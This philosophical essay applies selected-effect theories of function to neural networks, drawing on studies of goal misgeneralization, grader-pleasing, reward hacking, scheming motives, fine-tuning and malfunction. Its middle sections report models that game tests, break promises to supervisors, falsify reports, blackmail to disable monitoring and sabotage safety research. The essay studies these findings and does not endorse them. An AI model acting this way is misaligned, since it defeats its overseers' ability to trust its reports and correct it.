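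A selected-effect theorist can reply that this is the same goal written in two ways. As long as the variance is fixed, any network that does better by one measure also does better by the other, whatever the data. That is a good reply, but it also shows why we shouldn't infer a network's function from the name of its objective. If half the observed temperatures are 0 and half are 10, the best single prediction by either measure is 5, the average. Someone who heard that the network "maximizes likelihood" might think its function is to predict the most likely temperature. They might then count 5 as an error because that temperature never occurs, though nothing in the training supports that standard.

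### The assessor and the applicant

In more troubling cases, two goals call for the same outputs on most of the training data but different outputs elsewhere. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a bank customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores were close to those human assessors had given. SmartCredit's function could therefore be to measure how creditworthy people are, or to predict the scores assessors would have given them.

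When the assessors were wrong, the updates moved the program toward their number and away from the truth. The training history fits both descriptions, selection for the assessors' number and selection for the truth, only in the cases the assessors got right. The same is true of a chatbot trained on human ratings.

Training selects only for the score, because updates follow the score whatever it measures, but this doesn't explain what any particular part of a network is for. Every trait that natural selection favored raised fitness, and biologists still want to know how each one did so. Hearts did it by pumping blood and lungs by taking in oxygen. Similarly, every useful part of a network lowered the loss or raised the reward. An account of its function should explain how, and the answer could be that it tracked the truth or that it tracked what raters believe.

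Whether a model wins more approval by answering truthfully or by saying what raters believe depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. Suppose raters hold a false belief about 50 of every 1,000 questions. If their mistakes follow no pattern, a model can't predict them on new questions, so it does best by answering truthfully, which wins approval about 950 times. But if all 50 questions ask for the capital of a country whose most famous city is not the capital, a model could learn to name the famous city in just those cases and win approval every time. Shared misconceptions therefore threaten the claim that training selected for truth more than careless mistakes do.

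### The coin at the right-hand end

The best-known experiment on stand-ins uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Only touching the coin earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on many different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

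After the agent learned to reach the coin reliably, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but appeared to pursue the wrong goal.

The agent picked up many of the moved coins, but mostly by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that always moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, with the coin in plain view behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

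When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more randomization helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) scattered coins over only the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent could still find coins anywhere.

The original agent's stand-in might have been "reach the end wall" rather than "run right." To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going right all 114 times that it got there. The same rewards had produced a different stand-in in the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward is coming and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and they were no higher when a coin was visible.

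The game's code rewarded the agent for touching the coin, and running right persisted because it led to the coin. On this account, the function of running right is to reach the coin, just as the function of the frog's snap is to catch food. When someone moves the coin, the agent keeps the habit that training favored, but its surroundings have changed, so it fails in the same way as a gray squirrel that zigzags in front of a car.

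One objection is that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always coincided in training. Suppose another developer's code rewards reaching the end and ignores the coin. On the training levels, both codes would give reward in the same cases, so with the same starting weights and levels they would produce identical agents. Yet by the reasoning above, running right would be for reaching the coin in the first agent and for reaching the end in the second. On a level with a moved coin, a run that reached the end but missed the coin would be a failure for the first agent and a success for the second.

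A selected-effect theorist can accept this result. The theory already allows physically identical things to differ in function, as the Swampman's heart and Davidson's do, and the code that checked for the coin was one of the causes of the agent's weights. But if a training history is only a record of inputs, rewards and updates, nothing in it favors the coin over the right-hand end, and the function is indeterminate.

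### Being selected for something and pursuing it

The agent did not pursue the coin, whatever running right was selected for. Saying that a system pursues something describes what it does now, especially how it changes its behavior to reach the same result in new circumstances. Langosco and colleagues test this formally by comparing how well a system's path is predicted by the hypothesis that it is maximizing some reward and by the hypothesis that it is following an unoptimized rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent was goal-directed when it went to the place where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when it started from a new place.

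The test requires a list of possible goals and a prior estimate of how likely each one is, which are hard to provide outside a toy world. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. But we don't need a precise measure to see that an agent isn't pursuing the coin behind it when it jumps at a wall.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' games shows even more clearly that an agent can pursue something other than what its behavior was selected for. The agent explores a maze, where it collects keys and uses them to open chests. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.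 The training history isn't ambiguous here, because keys led to reward only by opening chests, so that is what collecting them was selected for.

A familiar example is the taste for sweet things, which presumably spread because it led our ancestors to nourishing food. Someone who drinks a diet soda is pursuing sweetness and gets it without the nourishment.

### Siding with the grader

A language model may be able to use whatever scores its answers as a stand-in, which the agent in CoinRun could not do. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what it predicts the grader will reward will behave like one that does what the developers want. Training can't correct the model that predicts the grader, because it earns a high reward when its predictions are right.

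In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) present a way to test whether a trained model sides with the grader or with OpenAI's leadership. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership wants honesty. The other learns the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, these beliefs must be the cause, and the direction of the difference shows which party the model sides with. The documents need to cover both parties because a model taught only what the grader likes might assume that everyone else likes it too.

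They applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without the tool. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early snapshot were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

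Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four snapshots and 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to everything they read.

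Like moving the coin, this experiment separates two things that usually went together in training and tests which one the model follows. Both mainly show what the model pursues. But here the tendency to side with the grader grew as training continued, which suggests that it had been earning rewards and that training therefore selected for it.

The evidence of a trend comes from only one training run, and on two of the four main coding tests the trend was weaker and more mixed. Training a model on invented documents also changes it slightly, perhaps in ways nobody intended. But Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership, and in most cases it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

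### The same cheating in a different frame

Programming tasks often have flaws that let a model earn the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model can make its program exit before the tests run, so that no test fails. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning such tricks can also change how a model behaves in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models in that study, after learning to cheat on coding tasks, also began to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage safety research.

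MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the model's training instructions to describe the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat and earned rewards for it, but it did not develop the wider misbehavior.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the way to pass was to cheat. In one version, the instructions added that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models that learned to cheat without such a sentence became more willing to do things such as blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, while those that learned with it behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. The effect may not be universal, since Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

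Anthropic's *persona selection model* explains the effect by what the cheating implies about the model's character. Cheating suggests a malicious assistant if nobody asked for it, but not if the instructions called for it. The paper compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

The rewarded behavior, such as exiting before the tests run, is the same in both cases, but what produced it may differ. An update strengthens whatever activity in the network led to the rewarded output. It might strengthen a tendency to break rules when doing so helps in one case, and a tendency to do what the instructions allow in the other. If so, training selected two different mechanisms that produce the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. This reading is plausible, but the experiments measured how the models behaved and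 did not identify the mechanisms.

Changing what a model says about cheating is not enough to prevent misbehavior. Before some of their models learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny also trained them on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. These models spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. Yet after they learned to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. The models' stated opinions were a poor guide to what training was strengthening.

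### Does selecting for reward produce reward-seekers?

AI alignment researchers disagree about whether a sufficiently capable future system trained by reinforcement learning would come to care about reward itself, as many of them once expected. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this expectation confuses what reward does with what the system wants. He imagines a person who presses a button to reinforce a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognizing and grabbing trash. If the robot has never acted on thoughts about the button, the presses can't strengthen such thoughts.

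Turner accepts that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but replies that it selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If the robot earns a reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. So selection for reward gives us no reason to expect a system that pursues reward rather than red objects.

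That reply works for perfect correlates, as in CoinRun, but it is weaker for imperfect ones. If raters can be fooled, a system that attends to the raters will get more reward than one that attends only to the task, and selection will favor it. Turner also noted that he hadn't analyzed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained language model. Unlike the robot, such a model has already read a lot about rewards and graders, so it may well have thoughts about them that training can strengthen. The late snapshot of o3 fits this picture, but it isn't a "reward optimizer" by Turner's definition, which requires a system to choose reward without the task over the task without reward. When the snapshot broke its promise, it both finished its task and pleased the grader.

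Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, try to put the competing predictions into one framework. They think of a model's behavior as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that push it toward certain actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favors cause training to strengthen it. They then ask which motives would do best by this measure, and find three kinds that could do equally well:

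- A model might seek reward, or something close to it, for its own sake.
- It might have some unrelated long-term aim, and earn rewards so that developers will deploy it and it can pursue that aim later. They call such a model a schemer.
- It might have a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and flattering users, that together earn as much reward as possible.

These models would all act the same way in training, so selection on behavior doesn't favor any one of them. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add a second factor, which works like prior probabilities in statistics. Pre-training makes some motives more likely from the start, and training may favor motives that are simpler to represent or quicker to act on. They also point out that the motives developers intend can be at a disadvantage, because a model that cheats when cheating raises its score will score higher than one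 that follows its instructions.

A schemer whose long-term aim is to make paperclips has never made one, so making paperclips can't explain why its motive persisted and can't be the motive's selected-effect function. The motive persisted because it led the model to pass tests and please the grader, as the other motives did. All three kinds of motive would thus have the same function, but they would lead to very different behavior once developers deployed the model. Mallen's *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that motives matter because they predict what a model will do in situations where different motives no longer lead to the same actions. Knowing a motive's function is not enough to make that prediction.

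Both sides of this dispute appeal to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but Langosco and colleagues note that people tend to care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have. Turner uses the same fact to argue against the claim that selecting for something must produce a system that pursues it.

Human beings are a decisive counterexample to that general claim, but a much weaker guide to what trained models will pursue. Our ancestors could not have aimed at genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model has the concept of a grader before reinforcement learning begins. Evolution also changed genes, which build brains that then learn for themselves, while gradient descent changes the network's weights directly. Mallen points out that much of what people want comes from culture rather than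 from selection in the ancestral environment. He expects culture and reflection to shape the motives of future AI systems too, and regrets that his original account said so little about these influences.

### What experiments could settle

Experiments can help most when two possible targets of selection required different answers at least occasionally in training. To find out whether a chatbot's habits were selected for truth or for the raters' approval, researchers could search the training records for questions on which raters shared a false belief. They could then test the finished model on new questions of the same kind. If it repeats the raters' mistakes on these questions but is accurate on others, that is good evidence that training selected for matching the raters. They could also train a second model without the original questions and see whether the mistakes disappear.

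How a mechanism works is also evidence of what it is for. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, imagines a scientist who sees a light bulb for the first time, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator as a model of it. Both get warm when she turns on the electricity, but the radiator doesn't help her understand the bulb, which produces heat through a mechanism designed to produce light. Matching what a thing does can therefore mislead us about what it is for. Examining how the bulb is built would help correct the mistake, because a thin wire in a glass globe is a strange way to build a heater. Likewise, if researchers found that a chatbot first works out the true answer and then adjusts it toward what a rater would believe, selection for truth would not explain the adjustment.

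Knowing how a network works can sometimes help decide between two candidate functions, even when both fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model learned addition only from numbers below a million. Its function could be to add numbers, or just to add numbers below a million. Millikan's rule is to describe a function as generally as the explanation of how the mechanism works allows. If the network carries digits from column to column in a way that works for numbers of any length, its function is addition, but if it has memorized a table, the narrower description is better. Researchers can examine the network to find out which is true, though their conclusion about its function still depends on accepting Millikan's rule.

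Moving the coin or changing a model's beliefs about its grader shows what the model pursues, not what training selected for. Training a new agent with coins in varied places shows what a different history would have produced, but it doesn't change the first agent's history.

For some pairs of candidates, no experiment on the model could show which one it was selected for. A network selected for low squared error would have the same weights and behavior as one selected for high likelihood with a fixed variance. In CoinRun, we could understand the agent's weights perfectly and still not know whether the game had rewarded it for getting the coin or for reaching the end. We would have to read the game's code, and if the code had required both, there would be no further fact about which one mattered.

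In such a case, someone has to supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that formed two hypotheses about what had earned the reward in training, in effect "get the coin" and "go right". The agent could not determine from its training history which was correct. When it aimed for the average of the two, it got the coin in 65.42% of the new levels. After a person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and picked the correct hypothesis, the agent trained on it and got the coin in 71.70%.

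## Which stage of a network's history counts

Each stage of a chatbot's training has its own standard of success, and the company uses another to choose which version to release. The selected-effect theory, as defined so far, puts no limit on how long ago the selection took place, so it leaves open which of these standards determines the chatbot's function.

### Functions that lapse

Feathers raise the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and only later because they were good for flying. If the earliest selection fixed a trait's function, feathers might not be for flying.

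Godfrey-Smith's answer, published in 1994, was that only recent selection counts. On his modern-history theory, whose definition Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, quotes, a thing has the function F if it meets roughly these conditions:

1. It belongs to a family of things, such as human hearts.
2. Members of the family are parts of biologically real systems of some type.
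3. Copying passes on a certain property from member to member.
4. Members exist now partly because earlier members succeeded under selection in the recent past, by adding to the fitness of the systems they belonged to.
5. Selection favored them because they did F, and they did F by having that property.

The theory's restriction to biologically real systems excludes neural networks, so anyone who applies the theory to them has to drop that restriction. The important requirement for networks is that selection be recent, which allows a function to lapse.

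Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, defends a similar theory and gives the example of animals that live in caves. Their ancestors had eyes because seeing helped them. In the dark, eyes bring no benefit but still take resources to build, and over many generations they shrink and work less well. The remaining eyes are vestiges, and seeing is no longer their function.

A trait can also lose one function and keep another. Following Darwin, Griffiths says that some primates first bared their teeth to prepare for an attack, and that baring them later came to express anger as well. In humans, the behavior only expresses anger, so it is a vestige relative to its original function.

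Griffiths did not want traits to gain and lose functions with every temporary change in an animal's surroundings. He therefore proposed that a trait becomes a vestige only after it has been useless for long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect it to have degenerated noticeably.

### What is recent for a network?

The closest equivalent for a network is a stretch of training long enough for a useless mechanism to decay. The rate at which weight decay shrinks an unused weight gives a rough idea of how long that takes. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight that nothing else affects loses one part in 100,000 of its size at each update. It still has 99% of its original size after 1,000 updates, and it takes about 69,000 updates to lose half.

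By this measure, a short period of fine-tuning would not end a function that came from pre-training, even if the fine-tuning never used the mechanism. Updates made for other reasons could damage the mechanism sooner, much as mutations damage the eyes of cave animals. But once developers freeze the weights, mechanisms no longer decay, and a chatbot could be in service for years without losing any functions because there would be no changes for selection to act on.

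Critics of historical theories have complained that these theories are too vague about when traits gain and lose functions, and therefore impossible to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of these critics remain unconvinced by the appeal to recent selection. Their complaint is weaker for networks, because developers can save the weights at every stage and see when a mechanism changed. But Godfrey-Smith did not define how recent the selection must be, and developers can't work that out from the saved weights.

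### Replacing a function, adding one or dividing them

Suppose a model developed a computational step in pre-training that takes it from a country to its capital, because the step helped to predict text, and raters later rewarded answers that named the right capital. If training on ratings can select for truth about the world, as Williams argued, there are three ways to describe the result.

Fine-tuning might replace the step's old function, so that the step is now for giving correct capitals and, as a means of predicting text, is a vestige. It might add a second function, as when an animal's bared teeth both prepare it to bite and express anger. Or the whole chatbot might be for answering questions while the step is still for supplying the word that usually goes with a country. Functions are often divided this way in the body, where a heart is for pumping and each of its muscle cells is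 for contracting.

The correct description depends partly on the kind of fine-tuning. When developers train a model on prompts paired with good answers, they still score it on predicting the next token, but in a much narrower range of text, so the function of predicting text would continue in a restricted form. In reinforcement learning there may be no existing text to predict, since a model can earn a reward for an answer nobody has written. The modern-history theory implies that after enough training of this kind, the function of predicting text could lapse.

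There is a complication, because many developers also penalize the model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its earlier behavior. If training finds the best balance between the reward r and the usual form of this penalty, the new probability of an answer is

p_new = p_old × e^(r/β) / Z

Here p_old is the answer's probability before this stage, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the only two possible answers are "Canberra", which earns a reward of 1, and "Sydney", which earns 0, and β is 0.5. If the earlier model gave each answer half the time, the new one gives "Canberra" 88% of the time. If the earlier model gave "Canberra" only 10% of the time, the new one gives it about 45% of the time. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from earlier training.

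The penalty is a recent cause of the old habits' persistence, but it preserves them because they resemble what the earlier model did, not because they predict text. So a selected-effect theorist could say that the habits now have the function of keeping the model close to its earlier behavior and have lost their original function of predicting text.

### The cipher experiments

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that pre-training has lasting effects on a model. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it. The paper compares language models to the human body, whose basic plan evolved for walking on four legs. Walking upright strains the spine in ways that contribute to back pain, which would be hard to understand if we considered only what the body does now.

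They predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. One such task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding means moving every letter back by the same number of places, whatever the message is.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely version of each by replacing some words with unexpected ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They shuffled most of the words in that version to make a third, very unlikely one, then encoded the sentences by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but only 13% of the very unlikely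 ones.

The mistakes also tended to go in the predicted direction. When a sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own". McCoy and colleagues explain this using Bayes' rule. A model that hasn't fully mastered the cipher has to guess, and the best guess depends on both how well a sentence fits the coded letters and how likely the sentence was to begin with. If the letters fit "owl" ten times better than "own", but "own" is a thousand times more likely at the end of that sentence, "own" is the better guess by 100 to 1.

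The size of the shift mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 82% of likely sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, even though that shift is no harder. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in text from the internet, and GPT-4 scored below 3% on every other shift. Frequency doesn't fully explain the scores, since GPT-4 did worse on 13, by far the most common shift, than on 1 or 3.

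GPT-4 still showed these effects after fine-tuning. McCoy and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their analysis because it was much shorter than pre-training, but said a complete analysis should include it. They describe a model that answers mathematics questions as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems."

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on it. On the cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It did much better than older models on rare versions of tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. A gap between common and rare versions returned on harder tasks. For example,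 when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

This is roughly what one would expect if both kinds of training had shaped o1, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that an analysis has to consider every type of optimization applied to a system. That is a better position than treating the model as a text predictor that people happen to use for other things. But traces of past training tell us little about function. Back pain is evidence that our ancestors walked on four legs, but not that this is still what the human spine is for. Likewise, a model's preference for likely sentences shows that text prediction once shaped it, but leaves open whether predicting text is still its function.

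### Newer models

GPT-4 and o1 are now old, and results from recent tests are mixed. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same 80 programming problems in common languages and in esoteric ones, which are deliberately strange and rarely used. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The models did best among the esoteric languages in Befunge-98, where the top score was 11.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to moving outside the pre-training data. But esoteric languages are also awkward to program in, so rarity may not be the only cause. The ciphers were a fairer comparison, because decoding a shift of 2 takes the same skill as decoding a shift of 3.

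Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reported very different results for models working as agents. Six agents scored between 5% and 100% in Befunge-98 and between 5% and 98.8% in Brainfuck, another esoteric language. For the best agents, the gap had almost disappeared. The explanation given in the title is metaprogramming, or writing programs that produce or change other programs. If an agent writes a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code, it succeeds partly by relying on a language that is common in its training text. Pre-training would then affect how the agent solves the problem rather than whether it does.

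*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports an October 2026 test that compares a base model with a post-trained one more directly. The models worked through tasks over several turns, and researchers varied whether the record of earlier turns included the models' reasoning or only their commands. When the record was in plain text and contained only commands, the base model wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 82% of turns, and the post-trained model did so in 87%. When the record included reasoning, the figures were 16% and 13%. Both models seem to have continued the pattern in the record.

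In the chat format, by contrast, every turn contained reasoning, even when the record omitted earlier reasoning. So post-training had greatly changed how the model behaved in a chat, but in plain text the post-trained model still behaved much like one that had only learned to continue text.

### Covered or removed

These results fit earlier work by Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), who found in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities a model had already learned. The model usually learned a small change on top of them. The researchers call this change a "wrapper", and it made the abilities themselves appear to have changed. When they fine-tuned a model again on a task where an ability hidden by a wrapper was useful, the ability came back after only a few updates. A developer could therefore accidentally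 remove a safety wrapper while training a model for something unrelated.

The study used tasks defined by explicit procedures, and later reinforcement learning may change more than the fine-tuning in the study did. Still, the study supports dividing the functions in at least some cases. If fine-tuning changes only how a chatbot uses the step from countries to capitals, the chatbot can acquire a new function while the step stays the same.

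A mechanism can persist without keeping its function. Griffiths points out that a useless trait can survive intact for a long time because no mutations have affected it. Suppose pre-training gave a model a mechanism for writing insults, because insults occur in the text, and fine-tuning then taught the model not to use it. If the insults return after a few updates, the mechanism was intact all along. On a selected-effect theory with no time limit, its function was still to predict insulting text, but on the modern-history theory it may have lost that function, although the weights are the same.

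A mechanism may still be useful but persist for some other reason. Schwartz raises this objection to the modern-history theory. He imagines birds with a mutation that makes their feathers worse for both flight and warmth. If the chicks die of cold before they can fly, selection keeps normal feathers common, but not because of flight. The gene Syk is a real case. Researchers studied it for its role in the immune system, but most mice without it died during development or just after birth, apparently because they also needed it to form blood vessels.

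Networks are especially open to this possibility because one weight can contribute to many tasks. The weights that lead from "Australia" to "Canberra" might also help the model answer questions about languages or currencies. Fine-tuning could then preserve the step because it helps with those other questions, even if nobody asked about capitals.

Schwartz proposes instead that a trait has a function if selection favored it for some effect at any time in the past and that effect has recently been useful. By this rule, a naked mole rat's eyes, which no longer see, have lost their function, but feathers can be for flying even if biologists can't show that selection has recently maintained them for it. The step would keep a function it acquired in pre-training as long as the same effect still helps the chatbot. But giving true capitals would not be the step's function just because true capitals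 are now useful. Some stage of training must also have selected the step for giving them.

Researchers could test whether fine-tuning maintains the step by repeating the fine-tuning without any questions about capitals. If the step weakens only when those questions are left out, they were helping to preserve it. But a step that already works perfectly may need no corrections, so no selection would act on it. Researchers could therefore also damage the step slightly and see whether further fine-tuning repairs it. Godfrey-Smith's definition requires selection that happened, while Griffiths also counts selection that would have happened if the expected mutations had occurred. If fine-tuning repairs the damage, the step can have a function on Griffiths's version even if the original run never corrected it.

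### Selection among released models

Selection can continue after training ends, when people choose which models to copy and adapt. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyzes 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and traces family trees linking fine-tuned models to the ones they came from. The trees vary widely in size, and models resemble others in their family more than they resemble models outside it. These families have real parents and offspring, which gradient descent on a single network lacks.

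The study also finds that traits tend to change in particular directions. Licenses become more permissive, multilingual models give way to English-only ones, and documentation gets shorter. This is descent with variation, but not necessarily selection, which requires that some models have more descendants *because* of a trait. Suppose 1,000 multilingual models each start a line in which every model has exactly one descendant, and in each generation a fifth of the remaining multilingual lines switch to English only. After three generations only 512 lines are still multilingual, although no model has left more descendants than any other.

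When people choose which models to build on, models could gain functions that no training run gave them. For example, people might often build on a model because it keeps its general abilities when they fine-tune it for a narrow task. If no stage of its training rewarded this, it would still help explain why the model has so many descendants. In those descendants, keeping general abilities could be a selected-effect function.

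A company's own choices could have a similar result. A company might test two versions of a chatbot and keep the friendlier one because more users come back to it. If it keeps choosing versions this way, friendliness could acquire the function of retaining users, much as Preston holds that copied artifacts acquire functions from what makes people reproduce them. The company doesn't have to reuse the old weights, since it can pass on the training methods and data that made the model friendly, as animals pass on genes for hearts rather than hearts. But friendliness has this function only if it is what brings users back, rather than, for example, a lower price. And if the company used return visits as a reward in training, the function would come from training instead.

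It is hard to tell from outside whether any current chatbot has this function, because that depends on why the company kept one version and dropped another. The people who make the choice may also be wrong about what they are selecting. Griffiths imagines pigeon breeders who favor long tails because they mistakenly believe that they make pigeons fly faster. He says that the tail, as a product of the breeders' design, is for flying faster, but its biological function is to fool people into thinking it useful. Suppose a company kept the version of its chatbot that sounded most certain, mistakenly believing it was also the most accurate. The confident tone's intended purpose would be accuracy, but it would have spread through later versions because it made the company's testers believe the answers.

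## When a model's error is a malfunction

A chatbot can tell a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia whether it is broken or working properly. To decide whether this false answer is a malfunction, we need to know how the chatbot produced it and what standard we are applying.

### Five kinds of failure

A wrong answer about a capital could be any of these:

- Damage: the chatbot used to answer correctly, but a hardware fault has scrambled the weights that lead from "Australia" to "Canberra".
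- Faulty construction: an engineer converted the weights to less precise numbers so that the chatbot would run on a phone, and a mistake in the conversion program ruined the same weights. The phone version has never worked.
- Mismatch: Poland moved its capital to Kraków after training ended, and the chatbot still answers "Warsaw".
- Ordinary error: raters trained the chatbot to name the right capital, and by the end of training it did so 95 times out of 100. It still does, and "Sydney" is one of the other five answers.
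- Unwanted success: the model has had only pre-training, and "Sydney" is a good prediction of what people write. The answer meets the standard that training set but disappoints the person who asked.

Only damage and faulty construction are malfunctions. In a mismatch, the chatbot's mechanism is sound but the world has changed, as it has for a gray squirrel that zigzags in front of a car. When a chatbot makes an ordinary error, it is working as well as it did when training shaped it, though it never worked perfectly. An unwanted success is a failure only relative to what somebody intended.

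Each kind of error calls for a different check. If the weights were damaged, an intact copy will answer correctly, and if the conversion was faulty, the version from before it will answer correctly. A chatbot that is wrong because the facts have changed since its training should still do well on questions whose answers have stayed the same. Ordinary errors show up as a steady error rate over many questions. Recognizing an unwanted success requires finding out what the training rewarded.

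Faulty construction is harder to identify in a network than in an animal. Selection on an animal's ancestors set the standard for its heart before the heart grew, so the heart can grow badly by that standard. In a network, training both sets the standard and builds the network. Suppose a mistake in the training program swaps the labels "cat" and "dog". The updates then favor weights that label cats as dogs, so by its training history the finished network has the function of labeling cats as dogs, and it does that well. The makers built the network badly by their own standard, but their mistake also changed the standard set by training.

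For a selected-effect theorist, a network has a construction fault only if something goes wrong after training, as in the phone version, or if earlier models had already established what the new one is for. Millikan could add that the training procedure malfunctioned, because its makers gave it the function of producing a network that can tell cats from dogs.

### Can software malfunction?

Some philosophers doubt that software can malfunction, except in a loose sense. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, divide artifact malfunctions into dysfunctions and misfunctions. An artifact dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car, while normal motors of the same type succeed. An artifact misfunctions if it does its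 job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

A side effect counts as a misfunction only if it is avoidable. Cars that burn fuel pollute, but Floridi and colleagues do not count this as a misfunction as long as avoiding it in a comparable car would take extraordinary effort. They expect the verdict to change as clean cars become widely available at similar prices.

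Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction, because every copy contains the same instructions. If one copy does worse than the others, the hardware is at fault. If all the copies do badly, the design is bad, and no copy falls short of its type. Suppose a programmer meant to write a program that multiplies two numbers but wrote one that adds them. Strictly speaking, they say, we should judge each copy as an adding program, and it adds perfectly, so the mistake is the programmer's.

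They allow that a type of software can misfunction in a loose sense. For example, a word processor that restarts whenever a user switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text has an avoidable side effect if a comparable word processor doesn't do this. But they attribute even this to a design error. They conclude that software is an exception to Millikan's claim that anything with a function can be defective.

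Part of this argument applies to trained weights. Two correct downloads of a model contain the same numbers, so neither can be worse than the other unless the hardware differs. But the reasoning about the adding program would also imply that every network works perfectly, because a network always computes what its weights determine. To call a network faulty, we need a standard other than its own weights, which could come from its training or its makers' intentions.

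Networks from different training runs are also more like starter motors from a factory than copies of a word processor, because they can differ in reliability. A developer can train ten networks with the same program and data but different random starting weights. Suppose nine of them classify 95% of test pictures correctly and the tenth only 70%. If the training recipe defines the type, the tenth network is less reliable than one can justifiably expect, so it dysfunctions by Floridi and colleagues' definition.

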